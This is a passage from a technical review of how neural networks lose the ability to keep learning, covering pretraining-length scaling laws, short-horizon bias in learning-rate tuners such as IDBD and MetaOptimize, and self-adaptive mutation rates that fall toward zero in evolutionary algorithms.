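This comes to 1,800 tokens per parameter for the 1-billion-parameter model and about 1,300 for the 7-billion-parameter model. If developers increased training data in proportion to model size, a large enough model would therefore reach its onset before training ended.

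How soon that matters depends on how much data developers use. A common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed computing budget is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the law predicts a decline only in models with more than 10²⁰ parameters, far more than any existing model has. But developers often train small models on much more data than this, because small models are cheap to run, and some of these are already past the predicted onset.

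The law is also imprecise. Its exponent is given to four digits, but the standard error is 0.10, which with eight data points gives a 95% range of roughly 0.58 to 1.08. That range includes 1, at which a larger model would tolerate just as many tokens per parameter as a smaller one. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 22 times the size of the largest one tested, the range puts the onset anywhere from about 2.4 trillion to 34 trillion tokens.

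Even this range assumes that a power law is the right formula. A straight line fitted the eight onsets almost as well, though it was worse at predicting each onset from the other seven. The two formulas give nearly the same answer for a model with 1 billion parameters, but for one with 7 billion parameters, the line gives 12.6 trillion tokens and the power law gives 9 trillion.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that their figure for 1 billion parameters is close to 2 trillion tokens, the point after which Springer and colleagues (2025) found models of that size harder to fine-tune. The agreement is encouraging, but those models had trained on a fixed mixture of text, not a cycle of languages.

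### Training on all eight languages at once

To see whether switching between languages caused the decline, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages. They probed the models' plasticity with Vietnamese after every 5 billion tokens. All three models still lost plasticity eventually. The 5-million-parameter model lost it sooner than the 27-million-parameter model, which took 475 billion tokens to fall back to its first score, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated.

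For that model, a steady mixture of languages slowed the loss of adaptability but didn't prevent it. This fits Liu and Mou's finding that gradual change is less harmful than sudden change, and it suggests that long training does some damage by itself. It also makes the agreement with Springer and colleagues less exact. If a steady mixture delays the decline in larger models too, a law fitted to alternating languages should predict that the decline starts earlier than it does in ordinary pretraining (the initial training on a large body of general text).

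However, the probe is always a sudden switch to a language the model has never seen. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained on a constant mixture becomes slower to learn a new language, but not that it becomes slower to learn more of the same mixture.

### Looking for a cause inside the models

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues checked whether three familiar symptoms followed the decline, and none did so in every model.

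The average size of the weights tended to rise during training. But in the 53-million-parameter model, it rose through the first seven cycles, while the probe results were improving. In the 106-million-parameter model, it fell between the eighth and twentieth cycles, after the probe results had begun to worsen.

Growing weights can still slow learning by lowering the effective learning rate. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) describes this in language-model pretraining with weight decay and a constant set learning rate. The loss fell faster than in a model whose weights stayed at a fixed length, another sign that a lower effective rate can help with the current data. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used a common weight decay value, 0.1, and cite evidence that a higher one keeps models more adaptable.

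Dormant units were concentrated in single layers. They made up more than 95% of the eighth layer in the 53-million-parameter model and nearly 80% of the tenth layer in the 106-million-parameter model. In the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, but the probe results kept getting worse.

The third symptom concerned attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that decide how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. A head's entropy, like a policy's, is high if it spreads its attention widely. The experimenters called a head "lazy" if its average entropy was above 90% of the maximum, which is like spreading attention evenly over about 500 tokens, and "collapsed" if it was below 10%, which is like attending to only two.

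Collapsed heads became more common in the 53-million-parameter model and less common in the 106-million-parameter one. Lazy heads became more common before the onset in the 106-million-parameter model, but only after it in the 12-million-parameter one. In some models a whole layer was affected, but the ninth layer of the 53-million-parameter model recovered after being collapsed for several cycles.

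An engineer who watched only these three measures could therefore miss a decline or wrongly infer one. Other researchers have found measures that follow the loss more closely, though in different experiments.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, measured how evenly a model uses the units in its feed-forward layers. This evenness, which they call "knowledge entropy", fell steadily during pretraining in two open models, OLMo 1B and 7B. They then took versions saved at different stages of pretraining and trained them further on biomedical text with invented facts inserted. Later versions learned fewer of these facts and lost more of their existing knowledge.

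Two quantities that both decline during training will always appear related, so Kim and colleagues also tested the link by making the inactive units of a late version of the model more active. The altered model learned more and forgot less, but it still did not match an earlier version with the same knowledge entropy. Narrow use of the units therefore seems to explain only part of the decline in learning and retention.

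Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, looked instead at the output layer, which converts a model's internal state into a score for each token. During training, the error signal passes backward through this layer before it reaches the rest of the network. If *g* is the error for each token in the vocabulary and *W* holds the output layer's weights, the share of the signal that gets through is:

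R = average of |Wᵀg|² ÷ |g|²

Suppose a new task requires the model to raise one token's score and lower another's. If earlier training has given the two tokens nearly identical output weights, the two parts of the error almost cancel, and the rest of the network receives hardly any signal.

Ren and colleagues further trained existing models of 0.5 billion to 3 billion parameters on about 100 million tokens of biomedical text. *R* fell for math problems, programming tasks and general questions, and the models learned all three more slowly. Neither change appeared for biomedical text. Restoring the original output layer recovered part of the lost learning speed, and helped most in models where *R* had fallen furthest (rank correlation 0.83).

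Forgetting may account for some of this result. The original models had probably seen plenty of math and code, and training on biomedical text may have made them forget some of it. If so, putting back the old output layer would restore old knowledge as well as plasticity. This objection applies less to the Vietnamese probe because the models had never seen Vietnamese.

Lei Dong, an independent researcher, found a more abrupt failure in *The Kinetics of Training* (2026). Dong delayed teaching small models to continue a sequence of tokens that had already appeared in the text. The models trained on ordinary text for a while, then received batches containing many repeated passages. A 70-million-parameter model needed about 500 steps to learn the skill if it received these batches from the start, and about 1,100 if it received them after 600 steps of ordinary text. When they came after 3,600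 steps, the model still had not learned the skill after another 4,400. Its loss on held-out text had meanwhile fallen smoothly from 5.46 to 1.63, with no sign of the problem.

The attention heads appeared to be responsible. Resetting the weights that determine where each head attends restored learning in all six runs, while resetting the weights that determine what it passes on restored it in none. The failure also depended on the data, since the model learned the skill when repeated passages made up more than about 70% of each batch. Larger models could still learn the skill after a longer delay, with the limit above 6,000 steps at 160 million parameters and above 8,000 at 410 million. Attention may have predicted the loss much better here than for Vietnamese because Dong tested a skill that depends directly on attention.

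### Evidence from larger models and other learning rates

The main uncertainties are the single probe language, the constant learning rate and the small models, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment with larger ones. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues chose the learning rates by training new models on English for 5 billion tokens and comparing their final losses. The best rate for a new model may not be the best for one that has already trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Repeating the experiment at several rates would show how much of the decline comes from this mismatch.

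Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, used a rate that decayed toward the end of training. In more than 450 runs with models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, they first trained on general web text and then either continued on code or mathematics or enlarged the model and trained it further. They found that the final loss *L* followed this formula, where *D₁* and *D₂* are the numbers of tokens in the two stages and the other letters are positive constants:

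L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

A longer first stage gives the model a better start, but it also makes the exponent on *D₂* less negative, so each additional token in the second stage helps less. The same formula fitted best when the second stage began before the learning rate had decayed, so these diminishing returns do not depend on one particular schedule.

For a fixed second stage, the formula makes a longer first stage either always helpful or always harmful, depending on the second stage's length, so it does not describe the turning point that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found. It predicts that heavily trained models will do worse than less heavily trained ones once the second stage is long enough. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover by training small enlarged models on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but the results were too noisy to show whether it occurs.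 Their evidence supports diminishing returns from further training, but leaves open whether long pretraining eventually makes a model worse at learning.

Results from models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters are mixed. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six open models on web pages newer than their original data, then tested them on recent news. OLMo2-7B, originally trained on about 600 tokens per parameter, improved by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama-3.2-1B, originally trained on up to 9,000 tokens per parameter, got slightly worse. The scaling law would put OLMo2-7B well short of the point where models begin to lose adaptability and Llama-3.2-1B far past it.

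The other four models improved, including OLMo2-1B, even though its 4.2 trillion training tokens were more than twice the number at which the law predicts a decline. Gains generally shrank as the number of tokens per parameter rose, but Llama-3.1-8B gained less than its ratio would suggest. Öncel and colleagues caution that the models also differ in architecture and training data, so the pattern does not prove that long pretraining caused the smaller gains.

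They tried between two and nine learning rates for each model, so a badly chosen rate is a less likely explanation than in the Vietnamese experiment. Models learned the most about recent events at a rate about ten times larger or smaller than the one that best preserved their general abilities.

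## Learning rates tuned for quick results

In the experiments so far, people chose the learning rate or its schedule. When an outer loop chooses the rate, it scores each setting by its results, and if it does so after only a few steps, it tends to select rates far too low for a long run. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named this effect short-horizon bias in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, derived it for a simple loss function and then found it in small image classifiers. Longer horizons take a lot of compute because tuning a setting can take thousands of updates, each of which requires simulating a stretch of training.

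### The one-step-optimal rate

Wu and colleagues used a model from Schaul, Zhang and LeCun (2012), in *No More Pesky Learning Rates*. The loss surface is a bowl, steep in some directions and shallow in others. In direction *i*, the weight lies at a distance θᵢ from its best value and the surface has curvature *h*ᵢ. Each batch of training examples shows the learner a bowl of the right shape whose bottom has shifted by a random amount, with mean zero and variance σᵢ². The expected loss is:

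L = ½ Σ hᵢ (θᵢ² + σᵢ²)

The σᵢ² part stays the same whatever the weights are, so the figures below leave it out. Let *A*ᵢ be the expected squared distance from the best value. A gradient step with learning rate α changes it to:

new Aᵢ = (1 − αhᵢ)² Aᵢ + α² hᵢ² σᵢ²

The first term is the remaining distance after the step, and the second is jitter from the noise. To find the rate that gives the lowest expected loss after one step, multiply each new *A*ᵢ by *h*ᵢ/2, add them up and set the slope with respect to α to zero. The result is the greedy rate:

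α = Σ hᵢ² Aᵢ ÷ Σ hᵢ³ (Aᵢ + σᵢ²)

Suppose the loss has a steep direction and a flat one. The steep direction has curvature 1 and noise variance 1, and its weight starts one unit from the best value, for a loss of 0.5. The flat direction has curvature 0.001, no noise and a starting loss of 50. With a fixed learning rate of 1, the steep loss stays at 0.5 and the flat loss shrinks by 0.2% per step. The greedy rate, which minimizes the expected loss after the next step, starts at 0.55, falls to about 0.2 within ten steps and reaches 0.14 by step 1,000.

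| Steps | Loss with the greedy rate | Loss with a fixed rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| 10 | 49.8 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 48.2 | 41.4 |
| 1,000 | 36.5 | 7.3 |

The greedy rate is ahead for six steps and then falls further and further behind. Once it settles near 0.18, raising it to 1 would lower the flat loss by an extra 0.08 on the next step, but the added jitter would raise the steep loss by 0.45. The low rate therefore always looks better in a one-step comparison. Over a longer run, the steep loss never rises above 0.5, while the reductions in the flat loss add up.

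The bias in this model depends on both the noise and the uneven curvature. Without noise, the greedy rate in the example alternates between about 1.1 and 10.9 and reduces the loss to 0.0003 after 1,000 steps, far lower than the fixed rate does. In noise-free bowls generally, the greedy choice is optimal if the outer loop also tunes momentum, the share of each step that carries over to the next.

Wu and colleagues prove that the greedy rate is best for every horizon if the curvature and noise are the same in every direction. With curvature 1, noise variance 1 and a starting distance of 1, this optimal rate falls steadily, from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on.

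### From the bowl to image classifiers

Wu and colleagues next built a noisy bowl with 1,000 directions and trained for 250 steps, tuning both the learning rate and the momentum. A schedule optimized for final loss reached a final loss of 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed settings and 63.86 for the greedy schedule. The optimized schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, while the loss in the steep directions hardly fell, and then lowered the rate. Without the noise, the greedy and optimized schedules matched.

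They then trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The learning rate followed a preset curve with an adjustable starting value α₀ and decay exponent β:

rate at step t = α₀ ÷ (1 + t/5,000)^β

By step 20,000, an exponent of 1 cuts the learning rate to a fifth of its starting value, and an exponent of 3 cuts it to 1/125. Wu and colleagues searched for the schedule that worked best after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. The best exponent for the shortest horizon was more than 100 times the best one for the longest. After 20,000 steps, the training loss was over 1,000 times higher with the schedule chosen for 100 steps than with the one chosen for the full run. The gap in classification errors was smaller, but a network trained with the 1,000-step schedule still made noticeably more errors on new images than networks trained with schedules chosen for longer horizons.

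In both of these experiments, the experimenters fixed the schedule before the final training run. In another experiment, they let an outer loop adjust the learning rate and momentum during training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. After every 10 training steps, the outer loop made 100 adjustments, each based on a simulated lookahead of 5 steps. That is far more tuning than would be practical, so a bad result would point to the short horizon rather than to careless optimization. From widely different starting values, the outer loop quickly made the learning rate very small, and training was much slower than with a hand-tuned fixed rate.

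Noise is part of the cause. Wu and colleagues removed it from the lookahead by using the same batch of examples for all five simulated steps. The outer loop then produced very high learning rates, which made training unstable. A large step that fits one batch well can be harmful on the next, but a lookahead that reuses a single batch doesn't measure that harm.

The online experiment passes the control test for lock-in, because the network kept learning well with a fixed learning rate. It does not include a recovery test. The task never changed, and the experimenters switched off the tuning after 25,000 steps.

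### Falling rates without noise

In a real network, the curvature changes during training, which can drive a greedily chosen learning rate down even without noise. *Stepping on the Edge* (Roulet, Agarwala et al., 2024) tested two classical tuners on deep networks, with every gradient computed on the full training set. One was a line search, which tries a large step and shrinks it until the loss falls by enough. The other fitted a parabola to the loss along the step direction and moved to its lowest point. Both did worse in the long run than a constant rate, and the rates they chose fell by three orders of magnitude.

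Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. A gradient descent step multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − αh, where α is the learning rate and h is the sharpness, so the weights settle only if αh is below 2. In most networks, sharpness rises during training. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, it can reach about 20 before the weights begin to swing back and forth, and these swings push the network toward less sharp regions. A tuner that requires a lower loss at every step cuts the rate before the swings begin. The sharpness then keeps rising, so the tuner must cut the rate again.

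*Directional Curvature from Armijo Backtracking* (2026) reports the same spiral with a line search on CIFAR-10, this time with small batches. Roulet and colleagues suggest that noise from small batches often weakens the effect, which may be why earlier studies had some success with line searches.

The proposed remedy is to take a step about twice as long as the greedy one, to the point where the parabola predicts no improvement. This stopped the sharpness from rising, and in the full-dataset experiments it beat tuned constant learning rates.

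The falling rate and the rising sharpness reinforce each other, so this is closer to lock-in than anything that happens in the noisy bowl. A constant rate would have avoided the problem. Roulet and colleagues did not test what happens after the task changes, but their line search always starts with a rate above the last one it used, so the rate could rise again if the new loss surface allowed it.

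### Warmup and decay in language models

Short tests can also favor learning rates that are too high. Language-model training usually begins with a warmup, which raises the learning rate from zero to its peak. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) varied the length of this warmup in models of 60 million to 350 million parameters. At high peak rates, a longer warmup often made the loss worse early in training but better later. In the best 128,000-step runs, warmup took up between 23% and 39% of training. Someone comparing results early in training would have chosen a much shorter warmup, and so a higher learning rate early in the run.

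Topollai and Choromanska explain this with a noise-free example that has two directions. If the peak rate times the curvature is 1.99 in a steep direction, each step overshoots the bottom and lands almost as far away on the other side, so the loss in that direction falls by only 2%. During warmup the product passes through 1, where a single step removes the error in that direction. A longer warmup spends more steps near that point but makes slower progress in flatter directions. The earlier result for noise-free bowls still holds, because it applies to a tuner that can choose any rate and momentum at each step, whereas a warmup has a fixed shape.

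They also made short runs more informative by fitting a formula for the loss to results from the first 32,000 steps. The formula has terms for the warmup's early harm and its lasting benefit. They then used it to choose warmups for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. On average, the chosen warmups gave losses 0.0016 above the best tested, compared with 0.0138 for the usual short warmup of about 1,000 steps.

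Even the end of pretraining can be too early to judge a learning rate. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compared schedules that lower the rate during pretraining with one that keeps it constant after warmup. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, lowering the rate could give better results at the end of pretraining, but the constant rate gave better results after fine-tuning. Engineers set these schedules in advance, so neither study concerns lock-in, but they suggest that an outer loop scored on pretraining results could learn to make a model less adaptable.

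### Does the rate rise again when the task changes?

The greedy formula partly passes the recovery test. After 1,000 steps in the two-direction example, the rate is down to 0.14. If the best value in the steep direction then jumps by 10 units, *A* for that direction rises to about 100 and the formula immediately gives a rate of 0.99. If the flat direction changes instead and its loss returns to 50, the rate rises only to about 0.18. The formula responds to the change, but it is as biased as before and learns the new task as slowly as the old one.

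The formula also requires the distance to the best value, which a real learner does not know. Schaul and colleagues estimated the rate from running averages of the gradient and its square:

α = (average gradient)² ÷ (curvature × average squared gradient)

The rate is high when gradients mostly agree and the two averages nearly match, and it falls toward zero when the gradients cancel out. In a test with one direction, the best value jumped every 300 steps. The estimated rate fell between jumps and rose after each one, only slightly later than the exact formula would have. The average loss was much lower than with any preset schedule of falling rates.

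That delay could be much longer in a system that had gone a long time without a change. Schaul and colleagues' method averages over more past steps the longer updates stay small, so after a million steps of small updates, a few surprising gradients would hardly shift the averages.

AdaGrad, a widely used optimizer, divides the learning rate by the square root of the sum of all squared gradients since training began, so the rate can only fall. If every gradient has size 1, the rate after 3 billion steps is about 1/55,000 of its starting value.

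Jacobsen, Schlegel and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-descent for Online, Continual Prediction*, ran a test of that length. The learner had to follow a drifting number through noisy observations, while the drift speed and noise level kept changing. AdaGrad failed completely, although a moderate fixed rate would have kept following the number. This comes as close to the definition of lock-in as any case among these tuners, but AdaGrad has no outer loop that learned to lower the rate. The cause is a formula that its designers meant for problems that stay the same.

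### Tuners that follow the meta-gradient

Hypergradient descent tunes the learning rate with the one-step meta-gradient. After each step, it adds a small multiple of the dot product of the previous and current gradients to the rate. *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2017) popularized the method and describes it as an independent rediscovery of an idea from the 1990s. The one-step horizon makes the method vulnerable to short-horizon bias, but the rate would not get stuck at zero. If the rate is zero, the weights do not move, so the previous and current gradients differ only by noise. Their dot product is then positive on average, and the rate rises, unless the average gradient is zero.

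IDBD, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1992, gives each weight its own rate and tunes the logarithm of that rate. Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, describe how it works for a learner that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. For an input *x*, a prediction error δ and an outer-loop learning rate μ, each step does the following:

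1. Add μ × δ × x × *trace* to the logarithm of the weight's rate.
2. Change the weight by its new rate × δ × x.
3. Shrink the trace slightly, then add the change just made to the weight.

The trace is a fading record of the weight's recent moves. The learning rate rises if the latest error would move the weight in the same direction again, and it falls if the moves keep reversing.

Degris and colleagues tested IDBD on a prediction task with 20 inputs. Fifteen were irrelevant, and the correct weights on the other five were 1 or −1, with one of them switching sign every 20 steps. IDBD lowered the rates for the irrelevant inputs, kept them high for the others, and did as well as a learner told in advance which inputs mattered. Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026) reran this task in *Learning to Forget* and measured an average squared error of 1.486 for IDBD and 3.628 for gradient descent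 with the best single fixed rate, so driving some rates toward zero clearly helped on this task.

A second test by Degris and colleagues checks for recovery. The learner follows a drifting number through noise of variance 1, and the typical size of the drift per step, σ, changes every 50,000 steps to a random value between 0 and 3. The best rate is:

α = (−σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4σ²)) ÷ 2

The best learning rate is 0.10 for a drift of 0.1 and 0.91 for a drift of 3. IDBD followed the best rate up and down, but RMSProp moved its rate the wrong way. RMSProp divides its steps by recent gradient size, much as Adam does, so it lowered its rate when the number drifted faster and the errors grew.

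Neither test covers an input that becomes useful after being irrelevant for a long time. IDBD could be very slow to respond, because the trace grows in proportion to the rate. Suppose the rate α has fallen to 0.000001, μ is 0.01, and the correct weight changes from 0 to 1. Ignoring noise, the rate needs about π/√(2μα) steps to recover, or roughly 22,000. Starting from a rate 100 times smaller would make recovery take ten times as long. The rate always recovers eventually, but this would be too late if the task changed every few thousand steps.

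*MetaOptimize* (Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Sutton, 2024) avoids this slowdown by making the size of the outer loop's updates nearly independent of the signal's size. In the paper's experiments, the logarithm of the learning rate changes by about 0.001 per step, however weak the signal is. If the signal keeps the same sign, the rate can grow more than 20,000-fold in 10,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, training recovered from starting rates several orders of magnitude too low.

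*MetaOptimize* also addresses the horizon by having the outer loop minimize a weighted sum of all future losses, in which a loss *k* steps away counts γ^k times as much. Hypergradient descent is the special case where γ is 0, and IDBD is a simplified version of the general method. Results were about equally good for any γ of at least 0.999 (a horizon of roughly 1,000 steps or more) and worse for lower values. Bootstrapped meta-gradients instead give the outer loop a target further along in training. Learned optimizers have the same problem because developers usually train them on short runs.

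Sharifnassab and colleagues tested their method only on fixed tasks. A network that has already trained for a long time may lack the large, consistent gradients that guide the outer loop when a new network's learning rate is too low.

Tuners can also fail by raising rates too far. *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2019) explains that a growing trace in IDBD can make a rate increase geometrically. To prevent this, Sutton proposed a maximum rate and a limit on each change. In Jacobsen and colleagues' long test, a related method called SMD followed the drifting number for more than 8 million steps before it diverged. *Swift-Sarsa* (2025) found that gradually shrinking an online reinforcement learner's rates helped when they started too high.

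The outer loop's learning rate is another weak point. When Degris and colleagues changed the size of the switching weights from 0.1 to 10, the best outer learning rate shifted by five orders of magnitude. A rate that works well on one task could therefore be much too slow, or unstable, on the next.

Ramesh and colleagues ran the longest test of repeated task changes in a neural network. Their method, FADE, uses the same kind of meta-gradient as IDBD to tune how quickly each weight in the final layer decays toward zero. The network classified handwritten characters one at a time, and the experimenters shuffled the labels 2,000 times, once every 2,500 images. FADE averaged 80.7% accuracy over the whole run, against 80.1% for the best fixed decay tried on the same layer. The tuner therefore did not stop the network from adapting, but FADE tuned the weight decay and left the learning rate fixed.

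## Mutation rates that evolve to zero

An outer loop that looks only a few steps ahead tends to choose learning rates that are too low. Evolutionary algorithms, which don't need gradients, can also end up with mutation rates that are too low. These algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, score the fitness of each one, copy the fitter ones and make random changes, called mutations, to the copies. The mutation rate sets how many changes the algorithm makes to each copy, or how large they are. At a rate of zero, every copy is identical to its parent and the search stops.

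In self-adaptive mutation, each candidate solution carries its own mutation rate. A copy inherits its parent's rate, usually with a small random change, and the algorithm then mutates the copy at that rate. Selection acts on the solution and its rate together, so a rate spreads when the solutions carrying it do well. No outer loop checks how a rate performs over a longer period.

Most mutations are harmful. If 1% of mutations raise fitness by 10 and 99% lower it by 1, the average change is 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.89, so a candidate does better on average by copying itself exactly than by mutating. But in a group of 100 mutants, the chance that at least one improves is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and the best of the 100 gains about 6 on average.

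Whether high mutation rates survive in practice depends on how often gains occur. When a mutant gains 10, its descendants take over and carry its mutation rate with them. High rates spread if this happens every few generations, but if it happens once in thousands, candidates that never mutate will probably have displaced all the others before the first gain.

### Digital organisms

*Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) tested this in Avida, a simulated world where small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each run began with 3,600 identical programs of 100 instructions. A program's speed doubled with each rewarded logical operation it evolved to perform, and faster programs reproduced sooner.

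The experiment tested 15 fixed mutation rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per program per generation, to find the best one for long-term adaptation. Each rate was run 50 times for about 15,000 generations. The lowest rate did best for the first 50 generations. A rate of about 4.6 gave the highest final fitness, but it took the lead only after about 230 generations.

The mutation rates were then allowed to evolve, with each program's rate having a 50% chance per generation of changing by a small factor. In populations that started at a rate of 10, the rate fell past the best value and ended far below it. In populations that started at 0.001, the rate rose for a while but stayed more than 100 times too low. On a scale where each point is a tenfold increase in fitness, the populations with the best fixed rate finished at 14.45, those that started high at 4.61, and those that started low at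 1.23.

Direct contests showed why the rates fell. Clune and colleagues pitted programs with the best rate against otherwise identical programs that did not mutate. In all 50 contests, the non-mutating programs drove the others extinct in fewer than 40 generations. Programs with rates of 1 and 2.2 also won every contest against programs with the best rate, in fewer than 800 generations.

The evolved rates were still too low when the experimenters used a different ancestor, rewarded a different number of operations, or changed the rewarded operations periodically. Making the rates change less often or by larger amounts did not help either.

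### Smooth and rugged landscapes

Clune and colleagues suspected that the shape of the fitness landscape was the cause. In this landscape, height represents fitness and neighboring points differ by one mutation. A rugged landscape has peaks separated by valleys, so a population on a low peak must pass through less fit forms to reach a higher peak.

They tested this with much simpler organisms, whose genomes were strings of ten letters, each A or B. Fitness depended only on the number of Bs, and every 300 generations the season changed, switching Bs between harmful and helpful. In the rugged versions, strings with intermediate numbers of Bs had the lowest possible fitness.

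With no fitness valley or a narrow one, the evolved mutation rates were close to the best fixed rate, and populations did slightly better than with it. As the valley widened, the best fixed rate rose but the evolved rates fell, ending orders of magnitude too low.

Clune and colleagues also isolated the effect of waiting for an individual to cross the valley. With a valley three steps wide, the best fixed mutation rate was 0.24. They ran 250 contests between this rate and a rate of 0.06, with every individual starting on the lower peak. The low rate took over in 24 contests, the high rate took over in 149, and the rest were undecided after 300 generations. When one high-rate individual started on the far side of the valley, the low rate never took over.

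The low rate won fewer than 10% of these contests, but every change of season gives low rates another chance. Each drop in the rate also lengthens the wait for the next gain, which makes a further drop more likely.

### Judging a rate by its best result

Kumar, Miikkulainen and Liu (2022), in *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection*, call this the vanishing mutation rate problem. An obvious remedy is to set a minimum rate, but they note that a minimum high enough for exploration early on may be too high for fine adjustments later. Their alternative, group elite selection, evolves the mutation rates as a separate population. Each generation works as follows:

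1. Keep the best solution unchanged and copy other solutions from the fittest part of the population.
2. Divide the copies into groups, assign each group a mutation rate, and mutate the copies.
3. Score each rate by the best change in its group.
4. Keep the best rate, and replace the others with copies of high-scoring rates, each multiplied by a random factor between ½ and 2.

In their test problems, a solution is a list of numbers, and a mutation adds random noise of size σ to each number. For very small σ, the surface around a solution is almost a straight slope, so gains and losses balance and the average change is zero. The best change in a group does depend on σ:

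expected best improvement = c × σ × steepness of the slope

The constant *c* is positive for any group of at least two, and is about 1.54 for a group of ten. A small positive rate therefore has a better expected score than a rate of zero, as long as the surface has some slope.

Kumar and colleagues compared group elite selection with a lookahead oracle. Every 100 generations, the oracle tried ten mutation rates by running the search 100 generations ahead with each, then used the one that did best. This takes too much computation for ordinary use, but it estimates the best long-term rate. Group elite selection usually came closer to the oracle's rates than the other methods.

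The table gives the final values reached on four standard functions of 100 variables from a widely spread starting population. Lower values are better, and the optimum is zero.

| Function | Best fixed rate | Lookahead oracle | Inherited rates | Group's best result | Group's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley (rugged) | 4.1 | 2.3 | 16.3 | 3.6 | 17.2 |
| Rastrigin (rugged) | 984 | 840 | 4,918 | 1,150 | 7,240 |
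| Sphere (smooth) | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1,611 |
| Rosenbrock (smooth) | 3,172 | 290 | 946 | 943 | 15 million |

Inherited rates beat the best fixed rate on both smooth functions and did far worse on both rugged ones. But when the population started closer to the optimum of the Rastrigin function, which is rugged, inherited rates did better than every other method, reaching 94 compared with the oracle's 104 (lower is better).

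Scoring each mutation rate by its group's average failed even on the Sphere function, a simple bowl to be minimized. With *d* variables, mutating at rate σ raises the function's value by dσ² on average, so a rate of zero gets the best average score. Inherited rates did well on the same function because selection favors individual solutions that improve, even if most mutations at that rate do harm.

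Group elite selection failed on MountainCar, a control task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Kumar and colleagues suggest that rewards were too rare to show which mutation rates were better. The method also did worse than the one-fifth rule at evolving image classifiers. The one-fifth rule is an older method that doubles a shared mutation rate when more than a fifth of mutations help and halves it otherwise.

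### Proofs that inherited rates can work

Other researchers have proved that self-adaptive mutation works well on certain problems involving strings of *n* bits, where the mutation rate sets how many bits flip on average. They proved this by calculating how many candidates an algorithm must evaluate to find the optimum.

Dang and Lehre (2016), in *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations*, gave the first such proof. Candidates were strings of n bits, scored by the number of 1s before the first 0. The search started at the all-zeros string, which was given a high score as an exception. Each candidate carried one of two mutation rates and had a 5% chance of switching to the other. With inherited rates, some candidates left the all-zeros string, and their descendants reached the optimum in roughly n² evaluations.

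With a fixed rate below about 0.41 flips per string, the population stays on the starting peak for a time that grows exponentially with population size. Above about 0.69, mutation destroys good strings faster than selection can copy them, and the search takes time exponential in *n*. The proofs do not rule out a fixed rate between these values.

*Runtime Analysis for Self-adaptive Mutation Rates* (Doerr, Witt and Yang, 2018) proved that inherited rates achieve the best possible order of running time for algorithms of their type when the score is the number of correct bits. *Self-adaptation in non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms on Discrete Problems with Unknown Structure* (Case and Lehre, 2020) studied a problem in which only the first *k* of *n* bits count and the algorithm is not given *k*. A fixed rate that is safe for every *k* needs on the order of *n* × *k* evaluations, while inherited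 rates need about *k*². If 200 of 10,000 bits count, that is 2 million evaluations versus 40,000, ignoring constant factors.

All three proofs assume a minimum rate above zero. They also assume non-elitist selection, in which parents do not survive into the next generation, and enough offspring to avoid losing good solutions by chance. Doerr and colleagues explain that keeping parents is risky because a good solution may have far too high a rate. Almost all its offspring are then worse, so the algorithm rejects them along with any lower rates they carry. The search can be stuck with too high a rate for an exponentially long time.

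Case and Lehre also require that a top candidate produce, on average, more than one offspring with a raised mutation rate. If it averages four offspring, for example, the chance of raising the rate must be above 25%. Otherwise, higher rates could die out before they proved useful. When two candidates have the same score, their algorithm ranks the one with the higher rate first, which pushes rates up as long as the extra mutations do no harm. Doerr and colleagues break ties in favor of the lower rate, but their minimum of one flip per string keeps the search going.

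In the problems studied by Doerr and colleagues and by Case and Lehre, flipping a single bit can always improve the score, so there are no valleys to cross. Their proofs are therefore consistent with what Clune and colleagues found on smooth landscapes.

Self-adapting mutation rates have also had positive results on harder problems. *Self-adaptive parameter control mechanisms in evolutionary computation* describes an algorithm that optimizes fitness and mutation rate jointly. The algorithm can escape local peaks that may trap a search with a fixed rate, and it beat twelve other algorithms on two families of difficult problems. In *Self-adaptation Can Help Evolutionary Algorithms Track Dynamic Optima*, Lehre and Qin (2023) found self-adaptation promising when the best solution moves during the search.

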